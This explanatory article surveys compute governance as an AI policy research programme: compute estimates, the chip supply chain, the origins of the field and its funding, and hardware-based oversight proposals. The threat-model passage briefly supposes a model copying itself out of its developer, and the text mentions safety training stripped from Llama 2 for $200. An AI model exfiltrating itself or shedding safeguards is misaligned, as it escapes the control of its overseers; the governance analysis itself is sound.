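# Compute governance as a research programme in AI policy, 2021–2023

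## Computing power, AI chips and the companies that supply them

Compute governance means using control over computing power, or knowledge of who has it, to pursue policy goals for artificial intelligence (AI). In this field, "compute" means both the computing power that trains and runs AI systems and the hardware that supplies it. Between 2021 and 2023, a small group of AI policy organisations came to see chips and data centres as the most promising means of governing advanced AI. Their work suddenly gained practical importance in October 2022, when the United States tightened its export controls on advanced chips bound for China. These controls require a government licence to send listed goods or technology abroad.

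Some supporters of compute governance want governments to use compute to oversee the companies that build powerful models. Others want to keep a lead over rival countries, and still others want to treat compute as a public resource and share it more widely. Critics consider compute governance a weak or dangerous policy tool. The dispute depends largely on how much computation AI requires and who makes the hardware that performs it.

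### Training, inference and FLOP

Most current AI systems are neural networks, mathematical functions that can have billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of text, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts the next token, and the training program measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Developers then refine the model with further training, for example on human ratings of its answers. Inference is the use of the finished model, with its weights fixed, for example to answer a question someone types.

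*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists data, algorithms and compute as the technical inputs to AI development, along with the skilled people who combine them. They write that training is the most compute-intensive part of developing a model. Work on frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time, now almost always requires a large compute budget, though some specialised systems achieve impressive results with far less. The case for governing AI through its hardware starts from the fact that data and algorithms are easy to copy, whereas compute consists of physical machines.

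Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication, and the speed of a chip in operations per second (FLOP/s). An AI chip is a data-centre processor built for the parallel arithmetic of neural networks. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally made to render images and which researchers began to use for neural networks around 2010 to 2012. The H100, made by the American company Nvidia, was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. It performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the number format long common in training.

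### Estimating the size of a training run

A simple rule gives the training compute of a language model to a fair approximation:

training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train a model on one token. To process the token, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

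Take Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

An H100 at full speed performs 10¹⁵ × 86,400 ≈ 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day, so the run would take about 440,000 H100-days. No run reaches full speed, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. At 40% utilisation, a realistic figure for a large run, it would take about 1.1 million H100-days. Meta reported 30.8 million GPU-hours, or roughly 1.3 million H100-days, so the estimate is about 15% too low.

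In a "mixture of experts" model, only some of the weights act on any one token, and the formula should count only those. An outsider needs both the parameter count and the token count to use the formula, and developers often keep them secret, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. The calculation also matters in law where a government sets a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies.

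Inference skips the operations that adjust the weights, so it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. A 1,000-token answer from Llama 3.1 405B takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which one H100 at peak speed could perform in less than a second. The total grows with use, and inference matches the compute of the training run once the model has processed about 47 trillion tokens for its users, three times as many as in training.

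### Why large runs link thousands of chips

Training Llama 3.1 405B would take about 3,000 years on one H100 at 40% utilisation, or about ten weeks on 16,000 of them. Developers also need many chips because of memory limits. The model's 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes. Training must also store the gradients and optimiser values used to update each parameter, which commonly brings the total to 16 bytes per parameter, so the model has to be spread over about 80 chips before training can start.

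Engineers divide the work in several ways at once. They split the large multiplications inside each layer of the network among the chips of one server, and they place successive layers on different servers. They run many copies of this arrangement side by side, each on different text. After every step, the copies pool their corrections so that their weights stay identical.

Chips in a cluster exchange data over links called the interconnect, whose speed determines how well they work as one machine. Inside a standard server of eight H100s, each chip can send about 450 gigabytes a second to its neighbours, while a typical link out of the server carries about 50. If too much data has to cross the slower links, the chips sit idle, so a buyer with fast chips but slow links has much less training capacity than the number of chips suggests. Developers typically concentrate a cluster in one large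 data centre to limit communication overhead, as Sastry and colleagues note. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, cables, switches and other networking parts have brought in 15 to 20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in recent years.

### The supply chain

Nvidia designs the chips that provide more than 60% of the world's AI computing power. Google's and Amazon's own chips provide most of the rest. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also covers two other large designers, the American firm AMD and China's Huawei. To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the peak rate of an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The totals depend on the chips' stated specifications and on sales estimates, most of which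 have uncertainty ranges spanning a factor of about two.

Making chips requires lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of EUV machines.

Nvidia has no chip factories. Like AMD, Google and Amazon, it relies mainly on the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make its chips. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, put TSMC's share of the contract chipmaking market at 75% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 72% a year earlier. Samsung of South Korea had 6% and SMIC, the largest Chinese manufacturer, had 5%. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reported that a rival firm, TrendForce, put TSMC's second-quarter share at 72.5%, close to Counterpoint's 73% for the same quarter. Both firms' figures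 include simpler chips for cars and appliances, so they understate TSMC's share of the most advanced chips. TSMC also does much of the advanced packaging that joins a processor and its memory in a single unit, and Counterpoint found that AI demand for this packaging also exceeded supply.

High-bandwidth memory consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. Only three companies have significant shares of this market. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix of South Korea had 50%, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). SK hynix's share had been 64% a year earlier, and it may already have lost first place. The investment firm Bernstein used Korean export statistics, not the companies' accounts, to estimate third-quarter sales of high-bandwidth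 memory at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix, according to 권's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026).

Many AI developers rent their chips from a compute provider, usually a cloud company. Amazon led the cloud market in the second quarter of 2026 with 28%, ahead of Microsoft with 20% and Google with 15%, according to Synergy Research Group figures in CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026). The gap between Amazon and Google then narrowed. Haranas (2026) reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* that Amazon had lost three percentage points over the year to the third quarter and Google had gained three. Their shares a year earlier were 29% and 13%, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), which implies about 26% and 16% in the third quarter of 2026.

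Cloud revenue includes a lot of ordinary data storage and business software, so ownership of AI chips is a better guide here. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It found that Google owned the most, mostly in chips of its own design.

Concentration varies along the supply chain. It is total in EUV lithography and very high in fabrication. A few large firms compete in memory and cloud services, and their ranking can change within a year. Sastry and colleagues add that the supply of AI chips is highly inelastic, meaning output cannot rise quickly when demand does.

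### Scaling laws

Companies buy so much compute because its effect on a model is fairly predictable. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, falls along a smooth curve as parameters, data and compute increase together. Such patterns are called scaling laws. The curve is a power law, and in their fit each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by roughly a tenth. Returns diminish, but a developer can forecast them from small experiments. Kaplan's group concluded that most extra compute should go into larger models. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this in 2022, after training more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion as the compute budget grows, at a ratio of about 20 tokens per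 parameter. A hundredfold larger budget therefore calls for a model ten times as large and ten times as much text. As a test they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on most tasks. Developers now often use more text than the Chinchilla ratio prescribes, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Scaling laws also describe a fixed training method. Better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, so a given capability needs less compute over time.

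### How fast training compute has grown

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) gathered estimates of training compute for 121 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. Before deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers), training compute doubled every 17 to 29 months. That is close to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. From about 2010, training compute doubled every 4 to 9 months. There is no sharp break in the data between the two periods, but the result is nearly the same whether the later one starts in 2010 or 2012.

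Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. At the central rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months and grows tenfold in about 17 months, compared with more than six years for a tenfold increase at the pace of Moore's law. The largest training run in Epoch AI's published findings is that of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 13 times the estimate for Llama 3.1 405B.

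Better chips explain only part of the growth in training compute. Developers have also trained for longer and used more chips at once, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* identifies the growing quantity of hardware in each cluster as the likely main driver since 2018. Epoch AI estimates that training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year, so most of the fivefold annual growth in compute comes from higher spending. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s. If a single run could use all of it at 40% utilisation, it could repeat the training of Llama 3.1 405B in less than a day.

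Whether frontier training compute can keep growing at its current pace depends partly on chip production. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, half the rate of frontier training compute. Leading developers can outgrow the supply for a while by taking a larger share of it, since Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier labs. Within a few years, their share may be so large that their compute can grow only as fast as the industry's total output. Epoch AI expects that this could slow progress unless production accelerates, which would be hard because capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

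## How compute became a research programme, 2018 to 2023

Research on compute governance grew out of two 2018 publications, one about how much compute AI developers used and the other about who supplied it. In May, OpenAI published *AI and compute* (2018), in which Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez calculated that the compute behind the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase in all. They counted a network's operations when a paper described it in enough detail. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by peak speed, training time and an assumed utilisation, usually 33%. For AlexNet, an image-recognition network trained on two graphics cards in under a week, the first method gave 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and the second 5.0 × 10¹⁷.

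OpenAI called compute "unusually quantifiable" because progress in algorithms and data is much harder to track. The company concluded that AI capabilities might increase rapidly, so work on safety and malicious use had to start at once. In a later addendum, it urged policymakers to consider increasing funding for academic AI research, because some kinds of research were becoming expensive.

The growth rate did not hold. Within two months, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) warned that developers would soon be unable to afford it. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (Lyzhov, 2021) found that compute had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, when the trend implied about ten doublings.

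### Hardware as a point of control

The other 2018 publication, *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Hwang, 2018), dealt with the supply side. Hwang complained that policy reports treated processing power only as something AI researchers now had more of. He followed chips through their design, manufacture and use, and concluded that hardware is more centralised, easier to monitor and less able to escape regulation than software or data. He called it "one tangible point of control". The policy tools he considered included export controls, support for domestic chipmaking and standards for the design of machine-learning hardware.

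Some of these tools were already in use. Hwang described how the Obama administration restricted sales of advanced processors to Chinese research sites linked to the Tianhe-2 supercomputer in 2015, and how the United States blocked Chinese purchases of chip companies under both Obama and Trump. He also warned that control over AI through chips might not last, because methods that learn from fewer examples could reduce the need for compute, and worries about access to chips could speed up work on such methods.

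Brundage, Avin, Wang and colleagues (2020) wanted AI developers to be able to prove claims about their systems to outsiders, and made three recommendations about compute in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*.

One idea was to build security features into AI chips. Many phones already keep face-recognition data in a secure enclave, an isolated part of the device that protects its contents even if an attacker controls the rest. Specialised AI chips lacked enclaves, partly because each new chip design would need new investment. The group hoped to combine such features with remote attestation, in which a device uses a secret key to sign a statement about, for example, the software it is running. Together, they might guarantee that a model never leaves a particular chip.

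Brundage and colleagues also asked at least one AI laboratory to account for all the compute used in a single project. An auditor could then compare the compute a company had with the compute it reported using, and ask what the rest was for. They did not want to make comprehensive accounting compulsory, since it was costly and nobody had agreed on a standard. Finally, they wanted governments to pay for academic compute so that researchers without a financial stake could test companies' claims.

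They saw cloud companies as a promising place to intervene, because one provider serves many developers and already has "know your customer" procedures. Later authors proposed making several of these voluntary measures legal duties. The hardware work has moved more slowly. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) drew on a workshop of policy researchers and chip-security specialists, and still treated how to build such mechanisms as an open question.

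In Washington, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) treated chips as a matter of national security. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave Georgetown University $55 million in January 2019 to launch the centre. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had led IARPA, the research organisation of the US intelligence agencies.

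*The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021), written for CSET, examined each stage of chip production to identify where the United States and its allies had the most leverage. A companion policy brief, Khan's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021), recommended ways to keep that leverage and use it to promote beneficial uses of AI. Brundage's group had looked to hardware for ways to create trust between developers and the public, while CSET treated it as a source of power over a rival state.

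### The GovAI list of June 2021

Both lines of work fed into *Some AI Governance Research Ideas* (Anderljung and Carlier, 2021), a list dated June 3, 2021, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that began at Oxford University. Anderljung and Carlier collected their colleagues' suggestions on subjects ranging from Cold War nuclear strategists to mind-reading technology, and Markus Anderljung wrote the part on compute. He suggested that interested readers also contact Miles Brundage of OpenAI, Shahar Avin of Cambridge University and Saif Khan of CSET, which suggests how few people then worked on the subject.

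Anderljung expected powerful AI systems to need massive amounts of compute in the near term. He thought compute was easier to govern than talent, ideas or data, because it takes up space, uses energy and comes from a concentrated supply chain. He then set out four projects.

Several governments were considering whether to give academics or safety researchers subsidised computing power. Anderljung asked why governments should not just give researchers money to spend as they chose. One reason to provide compute instead is that governments might get a discount by buying in bulk. Another is that universities might put administrative obstacles in the way of large purchases. But academics have an incentive to seek citations, and hiring another postdoctoral researcher may produce more citations than another large training run. If so, subsidised compute alone would not make universities competitive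 with companies. Anderljung also raised the possibility that a public-spirited body such as the United Nations might one day control a large amount of compute.

One project, on compute providers as a "node" of governance, examined what cloud companies and chipmakers could monitor or restrict, and whether governments should require them to do so. Anderljung reported Avin's unpublished idea for regulation under which organisations with access to more compute would face more rules and checks. Those with large amounts would have to report what they used it for. False reports could be illegal, and a regulator could carry out spot checks.

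Avin's proposal resembles the compute thresholds that governments later adopted, except that it bases an organisation's duties on how much compute the organisation has access to, while a typical threshold is based on how much it uses to train a single model. A company that owned a huge cluster and trained only small models would have to report under Avin's scheme but not under a typical threshold.

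Anderljung and Carlier also raised the question of whether to start with cloud or hardware companies. Cloud companies can see more of what their customers do. But the heaviest users of compute often own their machines, and only a hardware supplier deals with them. Anderljung feared that strict rules would drive customers elsewhere. His example was Parler, a social network that Amazon's cloud business dropped after the storming of the US Capitol in January 2021. Parler was back online with another host about a month later. He inferred that compute rules would need international coordination.

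Anderljung called China's access to advanced chips the best-studied part of the field, thanks to CSET. In Anderljung's summary, CSET held that China could not make the most advanced chips itself, and that the United States and its allies should keep it that way by controlling exports of chipmaking equipment, materials, software and intellectual property. CSET also held that they should then use China's dependence to monitor where chips went and to deny them to certain users, such as the Chinese state, supercomputing centres and military collaborators.

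Anderljung wanted the United States to use this power sparingly. He thought most of its value lay in keeping the two countries dependent on each other and letting the United States track China's use of chips. Sixteen months before the October 2022 export controls, he predicted that American policymakers would find it hard to hold back, and that heavy use would push China to build its own industry. He said he might be wrong, since the United States had let some supercomputers go to the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

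At Jade Leung's suggestion, Anderljung asked which cloud and hardware companies had the most influence, whether they welcomed or resisted regulation, and how they enforced their terms of service. He also asked whether these companies should sign something like a "windfall clause", a promise to share extremely large profits from AI with the public.

Most of the later agenda is already here, along with several doubts about it, such as the possibility that harmful systems will need little compute. Two later topics are largely missing: technical methods for verifying what happened in a training run, and security features in chips that could enforce rules. Brundage's group had included chip security features in its 2020 recommendations.

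### Heim's series and the compute dataset

Lennart Heim, who had trained as an electrical engineer, spent about 300 hours on the subject in the summer of 2021 as a fellow of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. He described the project as a trial of his own interest and fit. His mentors were Ashwin Acharya, who worked at CSET, and Michael Andregg, who worked at the hardware company Fathom Radiant. Heim wrote a four-part series for the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. "Transformative AI" in the series' title means AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

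Heim (2021), in *Transformative AI and Compute [Summary]*, estimated from 45 systems that the compute used in leading training runs had doubled every 6.2 months between 2012 and mid-2021. That is nearly fourfold growth a year, compared with the more than tenfold growth OpenAI had found. When a reader asked about the gap, Heim replied that it was probably due to both a real slowdown and differences in which systems each analysis included.

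Heim's figures came from a public spreadsheet that he, Jaime Sevilla and three others had compiled, listing the size, training data and training compute of notable AI systems. The same project led to *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* in 2022, and Sevilla and several of his co-authors founded Epoch AI that year. The dataset was useful because a rule about unusually large training runs needs an estimate of how large runs usually are, and developers rarely published how much compute they used. Heim wanted to make disclosing it a condition of publishing research.

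Heim turned to policy in the third part, *Compute governance and conclusions*, dated October 14, 2021. He presented compute governance as a subfield of AI governance and took his reasons for it from the GovAI list. People in AI governance, he wrote, seemed to agree on the goal of restricting access to compute for "less cautious actors", but not on policies. He based this on initial research and conversations in a small community, and did not say who would decide which actors were cautious. In a footnote, he considered it somewhat likely that governments would tighten export restrictions on AI hardware, and might legally classify it as a weapon, within the next decades. The United States imposed its new chip controls within a year.

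### The programme spreads

Heim went on to work at GovAI, and the number of organisations with compute specialists grew. His bibliography, *Transformative AI and Compute Reading list*, shows how quickly researchers took up the questions being asked in 2021. Its last major update was in November 2023, though it includes some entries from 2024.

In 2022 GovAI researchers advised the British government and a US task force on publicly funded compute. They favoured access for safety research and recommended that academics study existing large models through controlled interfaces, so that each group would not have to train its own. GovAI's work in 2023 included a proposal by Janet Egan and Heim for know-your-customer rules for compute providers, and a study of the data-centre industry by Konstantin Pilz and Heim.

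Other groups specialised in the hardware. At the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank founded in 2023, Erich Grunewald and Christopher Phenicie wrote an introduction to chipmaking in China. Phenicie had given Heim feedback on his 2021 series. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defence think tank, and RAND, a large research institute that has long worked for the US military, both published reports in early 2024 on governing AI through mechanisms built into chips. Yonadav Shavit had filled the other gap in the GovAI list in March 2023 with a detailed scheme for verifying training runs.

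The October 2022 export controls turned an academic interest in compute governance into an active policy question. In June 2023, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), an interview with a chapter titled "Compute governance is happening".

Researchers in the field remained closely connected. The February 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, the field's most comprehensive statement, had 19 authors. Four worked at GovAI and five at OpenAI, so OpenAI employees were helping to set the terms on which governments might regulate their own company. Three of the 19, Brundage, Avin and Haydn Belfield, had already written the 2020 recommendations together. Agreement among these documents is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent studies.

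### A funder's list of policies

On April 17, 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy published a list of policies that he thought would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. He had been the organisation's investigator for the grant that launched CSET. Two years earlier he had written that it was hard to know which policy goals would clearly help. Muehlhauser (2023), in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, now named a dozen, and four of them relied directly on compute:

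- export controls on AI models trained with more than a set amount of compute, for example what $1 billion could buy in 2023;
- security features on advanced chips, which could check compliance, limit how chips are used or shut them down remotely;
- a system to track advanced chips, with a licence for anyone who brings large numbers of them together;
- ways to shut down large clusters quickly, such as a power switch with no network connection.

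He also wanted a licence for developing frontier models, along with security and testing requirements, incident reporting and clearer legal liability. He considered chip tracking essential to the compute measures, because without it developers could evade them by using undeclared hardware.

Muehlhauser wrote that the opinions were his own, that none of the ideas were original to him and that none had received enough scrutiny. He disclosed an unpaid seat on Anthropic's board and said he held no shares in the company.

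In his footnotes, Muehlhauser disagreed with others in the programme. OpenAI, Brundage's group and GovAI had all supported more resources for academic researchers in some form, but he guessed that a national research cloud would do more harm than good by speeding up AI research and enabling more people to train dangerous models. He had also come to weakly oppose subsidies for US chipmaking. He saw advantages and drawbacks in the export controls on China, but thought the restrictions on chipmaking equipment helped to preserve a single supply chain that could be used for later safety rules.

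The economist Tyler Cowen reposted the list on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023), and objected to much of it. He thought the chip requirements looked like a plan for complete surveillance of computing, and he expected them to drive activity underground. He also complained that nobody had ever modelled the fears behind them.

### Money and influence in Washington

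Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, paid for much of this work. After the initial $55 million, it gave CSET another $8 million. CSET later announced that a new agreement with its main funder had brought the total to more than $100 million over five years. The centre had more than 50 full-time staff by July 2022, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Open Philanthropy also made grants to GovAI, Epoch AI, CNAS and RAND.

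Founders Pledge's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* describes CSET's mission as both producing research that affects US policy and preparing the next generation of policymakers. Matheny and Khan moved from CSET to posts in the Biden White House in 2021, and Matheny became president of RAND the following year.

In October 2023 Politico published an investigation by Brendan Bordelon, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy, through the non-profit Horizon Institute for Public Service, funded fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics told him that this network drew lawmakers' attention away from harms that AI was already causing and towards speculative catastrophes. They also feared that licences for advanced AI would protect the leading companies from competition.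 Open Philanthropy had granted one of those companies, OpenAI, $30 million in 2017, and its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in another, Anthropic.

Open Philanthropy's spokesman replied that it had played no active role in screening, training or placing the fellows. This reply answers the charge that it chose individual advisers, but a funder can also shape a debate by choosing which organisations can afford to take part.

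A second Politico article, in December, was about RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND staff had helped draft President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies to report very large training runs and computing clusters. RAND confirmed their involvement and said sharing its research with policymakers was part of its purpose.

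Politico's reporting established that people with Open Philanthropy funding had access to the officials who wrote AI policy, but it is harder to show that the money changed the policy. The US government was restricting China's access to supercomputer chips in 2015, four years before CSET existed, so the funders did not invent chip controls. They more plausibly influenced the reporting rules, because RAND staff helped draft them and researchers in this network had discussed duties that grow with compute since at least 2021. The grantees did not always share Muehlhauser's views. GovAI was advising governments on designing public compute programmes a year before he publicly opposed a national research cloud.

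## The case for governing AI through its hardware

Supporters of governing AI through its hardware want governments to be able to act before anyone builds a dangerous model. A government can find the thousands of AI chips that a frontier training run needs, count them and influence who gets them. It has much less control over the data, ideas and skilled people that developers also need. Sastry and colleagues set out this argument at length in February 2024.

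The argument is that compute matters a great deal to AI progress and is also a good place to intervene. Some inputs meet only the first condition, such as talented researchers, who matter enormously but whose choice of work is hard to control for governments that respect privacy and freedom of association.

### Why act before a model is in use

The scaling laws are the main evidence that compute matters, but the AI researcher Rich Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" adds a historical argument. Sutton observed that other researchers had repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into their systems, which brought quick gains, but that simple methods able to use more computing power did better in the long run. Access to compute also affected who could catch up with the leaders. According to Sastry and colleagues, the first groups to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3 either had a lot of compute or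 had received large grants of it.

Most governments regulate dangerous products when companies sell them or people use them. Sastry and colleagues expected similar rules for AI, but doubted that these would prevent the worst harms. One copy of a trained model runs on relatively few chips, so a regulator would struggle to find every copy after a theft or a public release. The harm a model does may also be out of proportion to how widely people use it. If someone uses a model once to design a new pathogen, the design can spread around the world. A model that only its developer's staff can use might still copy itself out of the company.

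Compute governance researchers concluded that governments must also regulate how companies develop frontier models. To do this, a regulator has to track an input that developers need, and the researchers thought compute was the easiest to track.

### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues rated each input to AI, and the finished model, on four properties:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
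|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders detect it? | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Can someone exclude others from it? | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Can outsiders measure it? | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Do few suppliers control it? | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements, and some cover very different cases. For instance, a company can keep an algorithm secret, but has almost no control over it after publication.

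Large AI clusters are easy to detect because they use so much power. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling and networking, as much as tens of thousands of American homes. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated that only about 140 data centres with a capacity above 100 megawatts existed in 2023, few enough for a government to watch. Detection relies on large training runs needing many chips close together, and would fail if developers learned to spread a run over many small sites. A determined owner might also hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant. Satellite images cannot show whether a data centre is running AI models, or which ones, and most large data centres contained mainly general-purpose hardware when Sastry and colleagues wrote.

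People can be excluded from using a chip because a chip that is busy with one person's computation cannot do another's, and whoever holds the chip can disconnect it. Algorithms are harder to control because any number of people can use the same one at once. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method.

But the power to exclude others lies with whoever holds the chip, so a government needs some control over that person or company. Heim made this point in a June 2023 interview published by Wiblin and Harris, saying that a cloud company can cut off a worrying customer at any time, whereas a chip that has left the country is much harder to control. Exclusion also fails once a developer releases a model's weights. Sastry and colleagues cited researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one graphics chip and $200.

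Compute is also easy to measure. Heim pointed out that data has a size in gigabytes, but a gigabyte of Wikipedia is worth more to a developer than a gigabyte of Reddit posts, and there is no agreed measure of quality. The number of chips and the time they run put a ceiling on what their user can have trained. Heim's example was 5,000 chips for six months. If these were H100s at 40% utilisation, the calculation would be:

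5,000 chips × (8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day) × 182 days × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A cloud customer who used that much compute over six months could have trained one model of that scale, trained ten smaller ones, or answered users' questions. Cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing, but those records do not distinguish between these uses. Compute would also stop being a useful measure if dangerous models needed so little of it that thousands of harmless projects used as much.

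Heim called exclusion and measurement "fundamental features" of compute, but the concentrated supply chain a "state of affairs" that could change. Few other industries are so concentrated. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which governments coordinate their nuclear export controls, covers goods that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some chipmaking steps have only one. This concentration would weaken if new suppliers mastered those steps, and export controls could hasten that, as Anderljung had warned in 2021.

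Sastry and colleagues found the nuclear comparison encouraging because inspectors have tracked uranium and its enrichment for decades, but they also listed its weaknesses. Chips give off no radiation, so customs officers cannot detect them as they would nuclear material. Someone with a published bomb design must still obtain uranium or plutonium, which is hard, whereas anyone who downloads a model's weights can use the model without training it.

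### Three uses

In his 2023 interview, Heim said governments could use compute to gain knowledge, to influence who has computing power and to enforce rules. Eight months later, he and his co-authors called these uses visibility, allocation and enforcement. They described several policies for each, and noted that the 19 authors differed widely over which policies, if any, would be desirable.

The most developed visibility policy was the reporting requirement in President Biden's October 2023 executive order. Companies had to report any model they were training, or planning to train, with more than 10²⁶ operations, and share the results of their safety tests. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Sastry and colleagues knew of no public model above the general threshold. They calculated that renting enough compute for a run the size of GPT-4's would cost about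 $100 million. On the same assumptions, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $500 million, which only large companies could pay.

Reporting was already in force, but the authors warned that a regulator holding such reports would be an attractive target for spies, and that leaks could help rivals catch up. President Trump revoked the order, the authors' main practical example, in January 2025. It had been in force for less than 15 months, too short a time to show whether reporting made anyone safer.

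Several governments already allocated compute in a mild form by giving researchers computing time. Sastry and colleagues considered a much stronger version, a "compute reserve", in which a government or group of governments would buy most or all of the newest AI chips at market prices, then sell or lease them at a pace it considered safe. If a six-monthly review found that AI was advancing too quickly, the reserve might let buyers have half their order and hold back the rest for at least six more months. Meanwhile, it could rent out the stored chips for less risky work, such as rendering graphics.

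Because the reserve would pay full price, chipmakers would still have a reason to build factories, which a simple limit on production would weaken. The reserve would also be very expensive. Stored chips lose value as better ones appear, and the extra demand would probably raise prices for everyone. The paper cited oil reserves and central banks as precedents, but acknowledged that societies rarely give officials power over the pace of a whole technical field, and left open whether doing so would be wise. The reserve was a thought experiment, and no institution was ready to run it.

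One proposal for enforcement was to limit how chips connect to each other. Each chip would exchange data at full speed with a fixed group of approved partners and very slowly with all others. Someone who bought thousands of chips could not then combine them efficiently for a frontier training run. Heim explained in 2023 that he did not mind a chip working with 100 others but did mind one working with 10,000. In October 2023, the US Commerce Department asked for public comments on technical limits of this kind. Sastry and colleagues called hardware enforcement as a whole "highly speculative" and said nobody had shown that it would work or withstand attack.

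Heim cited Nvidia's attempt to limit cryptocurrency mining on its gaming cards as a cautionary example. When miners were buying up the cards, the company added software that recognised how mining for the cryptocurrency Ethereum used a card's memory and then slowed the card down. Nvidia later released a version without the limit by accident, hackers stole some of the company's source code in 2022, and users eventually got around the restriction. Heim thought AI training would be harder to recognise, because its patterns change with the design of the model and developers could disguise them. A government trying to restrain a rival state would also face far better-funded opponents than Nvidia did.

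He saw more promise in mechanisms that let developers prove what they had done with their chips. He also thought any such mechanism would be safer in a cloud company's data centre, where customers never touch the hardware.

### From importance to control

*To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) described compute governance as particularly important "because it is feasible". Feasibility is a good reason to examine a policy tool, but the tool's importance depends on how much of the danger it can address. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Heim, Anderljung and colleagues), a summary of the longer paper for GovAI, was more cautious. It said that governing compute could be effective but could also create new risks for society.

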